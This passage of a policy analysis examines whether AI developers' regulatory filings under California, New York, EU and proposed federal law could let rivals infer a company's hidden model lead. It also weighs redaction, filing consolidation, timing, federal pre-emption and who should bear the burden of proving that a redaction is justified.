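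| 18 August | OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks | Response to the incident | The launch might slip, but by weeks, not months |
| 26 August | Reports on the Hugging Face attack | Response to the incident | OpenAI was running cyber tests with about 1,200 agents in July |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra "critical" | Voluntary | OpenAI rated it above all its earlier models in hacking |
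| 3 September | First customers got access | Commercial choice; a law compelled the accompanying reports | Customers could start measuring the released lead |

No law compelled OpenAI to publish any of the items before 3 September. The public reports that California and the EU require were due only at release, and New York's act was not yet in force.

A rival could calculate from the August statement that OpenAI had Astra in some form at least 27 days before release. If the rival expected to match Astra on 7 January 2027, it could estimate OpenAI's internal lead at five months or more. The July agents may not have been running on Astra, but a rival that assumed they were could conclude that OpenAI had the model by 11 July, when the attack began. That would raise the minimum lead to almost six months.

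The confidential filings could have supplied an earlier date. If Astra's training passed the European threshold, OpenAI would normally have had to notify the Commission around the start of the run. In California, a company that reports by calendar quarter would file its July to September summary only after the launch. But if staff were already using Astra in June, an honest April to June summary might have mentioned a much stronger internal model. Even a vague mention would have let a reader conclude that Astra was in use at least 65 days before release, instead of at least 27.

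### How much the filings add

The value of a filing depends on how good the observer's other evidence is. If two independent estimates of a date have typical errors of *a* and *b* months, the best combination of them has a typical error of

1 / √(1/*a*² + 1/*b*²).

A vague filing might have a typical error of three months. For a released model, public tests might already be accurate to within about one month, and adding the filing would reduce that error only to 0.95 months. For an internal model, the other evidence might be off by four months, and the same filing would reduce that error to 2.4 months. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two results does not depend much on the exact numbers.

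On one reading of the evidence, the laws hardly matter to a rival. Within days of a release, tests show how far ahead the new model is, and the published filings come out on the same day as the product. Even before release, the most useful facts about Astra came from OpenAI's own announcements, and those about GLM-5.5 came from people who talked to reporters. An American competitor also hires from the same small group of researchers as OpenAI, so it probably starts with better information than a competitor in China.

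On the other reading, the filings could tell rivals something new, because outsiders know little about unreleased models. Toner told the Senate that even Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into AI development at private companies. Companies can stop volunteering information at any time and leaks are unpredictable, but every large developer must file a summary each quarter, whether or not it has good news. Toner argues that the facts most useful to the public, such as how far a company has automated its own research, overlap little with trade secrets. That is right about the methods a rival would need to copy a model. But the extent of automation is itself information about a company's lead, and a rival could use it without learning how the company did it.

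The second reading is right about where a filing could matter most, but the first is closer to what a rival company can lawfully obtain today. Nearly all the information developers must report about unreleased models is confidential, so the observer who gains most is one who can get into a regulator's files but not the developer's. The main published exception is the notice a developer must post when it changes its safety framework. That notice would not have revealed Astra's new rating, because OpenAI's framework already contained a "critical" level that Astra could reach without any change to the framework.

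## Ways to limit combination and what they cost

The mosaic argument depends on all five of its premises, so making any one of them false is enough to keep filings from revealing a lead. A developer can make its filings harder to link. A legislature can require fewer filings or delay rivals' access until the information is out of date. Most of these measures also keep information from regulators and the public.

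### Redaction

Redaction mainly makes it harder for an observer to link one item to another. Without a date or a model's name, a sentence about internal testing is hard to match with anything else. The California Legislature allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, safety or security or to comply with another law, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes a similar limit in New York's act. The developer makes the redactions without asking the state first.

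The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the same kind of developer nationally, would also let companies redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". They would have to send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could set standards for the reasons companies give for redactions.

Redaction applies only to published documents, so it doesn't stop someone who steals a regulator's files. It also fails if the same fact is available elsewhere. A developer might cut every training date from its American system card but still have to state the month it last collected data in its European training-data summary.

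Evidence on how developers used redaction in 2026 is thin. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, describes safety frameworks as "often" public in redacted form. That may refer more to what the laws allow than to what companies do, and it doesn't show how much companies remove. Developers must normally publish a reason for each redaction, so a researcher could collect and count the reasons.

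The state penalties do little to discourage a company from cutting too much. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* calls potentially trivial for companies of this size. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The federal bill, however, would count each day as a separate violation, so an unjustified cut left online for 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

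### Checking documents alone or together

A lawyer who checks each document separately can approve all of them without noticing what they reveal together. Staff began using the hypothetical model on 10 July 2027, and customers could buy it from 15 November. Suppose the company's published framework commits it to reviewing every internally used model on the first day of each month, and the draft system card reports that this model passed four reviews before release.

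A rival with both the framework and the card can work out roughly when staff started using the model, though neither document seems to need redaction by itself. The framework doesn't mention the model, and the only date in the card is the release date, 15 November. The rival can count back from that date to reviews on the first of November, October, September and August, which means staff started using the model after 1 July and no later than 1 August.

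A lawyer who looks for combinations will tend to remove too much. Twenty published items form 190 pairs, and each item belongs to 19 of them. Suppose the lawyer mistakes 1 per cent of harmless pairs for revealing ones, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one false alarm involves a given harmless item is

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17 per cent.

That figure covers only pairs, and 20 items form more than a million groups of two or more. A cautious lawyer will also worry about documents that the company has never seen but a rival might hold. The lawyer can then justify any cut, which was Pozen's complaint about government agencies.

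The American rule on classification by compilation limits this, because it applies only if the collection reveals something that the individual items do not. To apply that test to the draft system card, the company has to establish what readers already knew. Suppose it had announced on 1 October that a model in internal use prompted its framework change of 1 September. A rival would then know that staff had the model at least 75 days before release. The card's mention of four reviews raises that minimum to 106 days and adds a maximum of 136. Neither document reveals this range alone, so the company has grounds to replace "four reviews" with "several".

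If a newspaper had reliably reported in August that staff started using the model in the second week of July, the company would have no such grounds, because the review count would give a wider range of possible start dates than readers already had.

The compilation rule also requires identifiable damage, and the company's case is weaker here. The company would have to explain what a rival could do with "106 to 136 days" but not with "at least 75". Without the number of reviews, the public would lose a way to check whether the company kept its promise to hold one every month.

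### Fewer filings

Another approach is to give observers fewer items to combine. One system card can already serve as the public report in both states. If a company wrote a separate report for each state, a rival could compare details, such as "several months" of internal testing in one and testing "since the summer" in the other. A single card avoids this, but readers lose the chance to notice that a company has told two states different things.

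The number of incident reports could also fall if California accepted a federal reporting scheme in place of its own. A developer that chose the federal scheme would violate state law if it broke the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify, since its deadline is 72 hours and it covers any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

California would then depend on a federal agency to tell it about a dangerous incident. The change would do little to limit what an observer can infer, because two reports of one incident mostly repeat each other. It would do more to reduce the risk of theft, because one fewer place would hold a copy.

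### The state of federal pre-emption

A single federal law could replace most of the American filings at once, but Congress has not passed one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override state AI laws up to the end of November: an executive order from December 2025, a White House framework from March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate those laws.

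Congress has wavered on pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported on a draft by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

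The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would apply to laws already in force. However, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets.

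Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan then proposed a weaker form of pre-emption. Under her outline of 19 November, federal law would set a minimum standard, and state laws that protect the public more would stay in force. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him.

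A federal law is unlikely to arrive soon. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel discussion held on 1 December. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive law would pass in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, expected some federal movement but had doubts about how comprehensive it would be.

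Catastrophic risk, the subject of the Californian and New York filings, draws more agreement than AI law in general. Fiefia opposes broad pre-emption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. It wants federal oversight of national and international risks, with states keeping room to govern how people use AI. The California and New York laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

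Whether a federal law reduces the number of filings depends on which version passes. The table shows how many internal-use summaries one large developer would file in a year if every authority wanted them quarterly.

| Arrangement | Summaries a year | Offices that receive them |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York in 2027 | 8 | 2 |
| Federal law that displaces both state laws | 4 | 1, plus state attorneys general who opt in |
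| Federal floor, if both state laws survive | 12 | 3, plus state attorneys general who opt in |

The opt-in clause could undo much of the security gain. It lets any state attorney general receive the confidential reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, apparently including the summaries. If a thief again has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one office, replacing two state offices with one federal office lowers the chance of a copy being stolen from 19 per cent to 10. If five attorneys general opt in, six offices hold copies and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

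The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also make more information public. Developers would have to publish a redacted audit report every year and put their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which makes the transparency reports easier to compare. The Under Secretary would publish a list of large developers, which the bill defines partly by spending of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Adding a newcomer to the list would therefore reveal something about its resources.

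Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. If developers had to publish how much of their research AI performs, rivals would learn more about a developer's lead than they can from the current American reports. No American statute would affect what developers file in Brussels or Beijing.

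### Timing and vaguer wording

If reporting dates are aligned so that two summaries cover the same quarter, combining them does not narrow down when an event happened, because both place it in the same three months. A developer can align the dates itself in California but needs the office's agreement in New York.

Giving two offices summaries for the same quarters delays the first warning of an event, compared with staggering the quarters. When the quarters match, the average wait from an event at a random time to the end of the quarter is 45 days. If one office's quarters start halfway through the other's, the average wait until the next quarter ends is about 23 days.

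Less frequent reports would have a greater drawback, because regulators would learn about new models later. Under quarterly reporting, regulators should learn by 30 October, 16 days before release, about the model that staff began using on 10 July. With half-yearly periods and the same 30-day deadline, they might not learn of it until 30 January, 76 days after customers could buy it. Incident reports would still arrive within days, but they cover dangers that have already appeared.

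Delaying publication is meant to limit the harm that the knowledge can do. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer postpone its public report on a model if it supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report on time. According to CSIS, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations. It might have qualified for the delay if its agreements imposed confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The clause has no time limit, so the public would never see the report if a company never released such a model more widely.

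A short delay hides little about the size of a lead. If the lead drifts at random by half a month each month, a 16-month delay adds a typical error of two months to an estimate of it. By then the developer has probably replaced the model, so the report is of little use to anyone checking whether it is safe. Delay could also make it harder for rivals to slow down together, since restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on seeing a competitor's progress soon enough.

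Vaguer wording gives an observer such a wide range that combining it with other ranges adds little. In Al Ameen's experiment, vaguer wording hid facts that appeared in one place, so a developer would have to use the same vague phrase in every document. The developer would also have to avoid misleading readers, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

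Published AI safety reports contain little detail that could be removed without loss. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

### A reviewer who sees the whole record

A reviewer who compared each draft with everything the company had already filed could have caught the review count before publication. The reviewer would test each premise of the mosaic argument, including whether the combination is new and whether removing the item would prevent it. Neither SB 53 nor the parts of the federal bill on redaction and audits assign anyone this task.

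Only someone who sees several companies' filings can check whether an anonymised total exposes one of them. The Under Secretary would be well placed to do this check, with unredacted copies from every developer. But one office would then hold all the texts that most need protection, which California and New York now let companies keep to themselves.

An auditor could work inside the company instead. The federal bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. To protect trade secrets, the company could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Under those rules, the auditor could check the company's record without creating another copy that could be stolen, but couldn't compare it with a competitor's.

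Yearly visits are also too infrequent for this purpose. The company must publish framework changes within 30 days and transparency reports by the day of release, so the auditor would have to be available whenever it published. Waiting for the auditor to approve a report would delay either the model's launch or the public's information about its risks.

### Who should have to prove it

SB 53 lets a developer redact first and leaves it to the Attorney General to object afterward. In a civil case, the Attorney General would normally have to prove that a redaction was unnecessary, perhaps before seeing the redacted text.

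The security argument for this arrangement is that nobody can take back published information. A developer doesn't know what its rivals hold, so a rule requiring it to identify every missing piece would force it to publish some items that complete a mosaic. American agencies made this argument about state secrets, and most judges accepted it. Supporters of a single national standard have given other reasons in the debate over a federal AI law. Schruers stresses what inconsistent rules cost companies, and the Office of Rep. Obernolte says it wants to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

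The accountability argument starts with the developer, which wrote the filings, knows the true date, and has a commercial reason to hide it. A late warning can also do irreversible damage. SB 53 is criticized in a Stanford Law School essay for expecting companies to articulate what they do without proving that it works. That criticism is about safety measures, but it applies even more to redactions, because a reader can't see what the company removed. In the detainee case, Judge Tatel answered that an agency can explain sensitive reasons in private, and a company could do the same.

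People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the burden of proof. Suppose that wrongly publishing an item does ten times as much damage as wrongly withholding it. Withholding is then better if the mosaic argument has more than a 1 in 11 chance of holding, or about 9 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. An argument with five premises that are each 80 per cent likely has a 33 per cent chance of holding, which is enough to justify withholding the item under the first assumption but not the second.

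A workable compromise would let the developer redact at once but require a short private explanation of which items combine, what they reveal, and why readers don't already know it. The company in the example could do this in a few sentences about its framework, the review count and the notice of 1 October. It would need to know only what is public, not what secrets a rival holds. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could probably require such explanations through the standards for justifying redactions.

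The explanation would put the separate pieces of information together and show what they reveal. Anyone who stole it would not need the other filings, so the company should keep it on its own premises and let the auditor or the Attorney General read it there.
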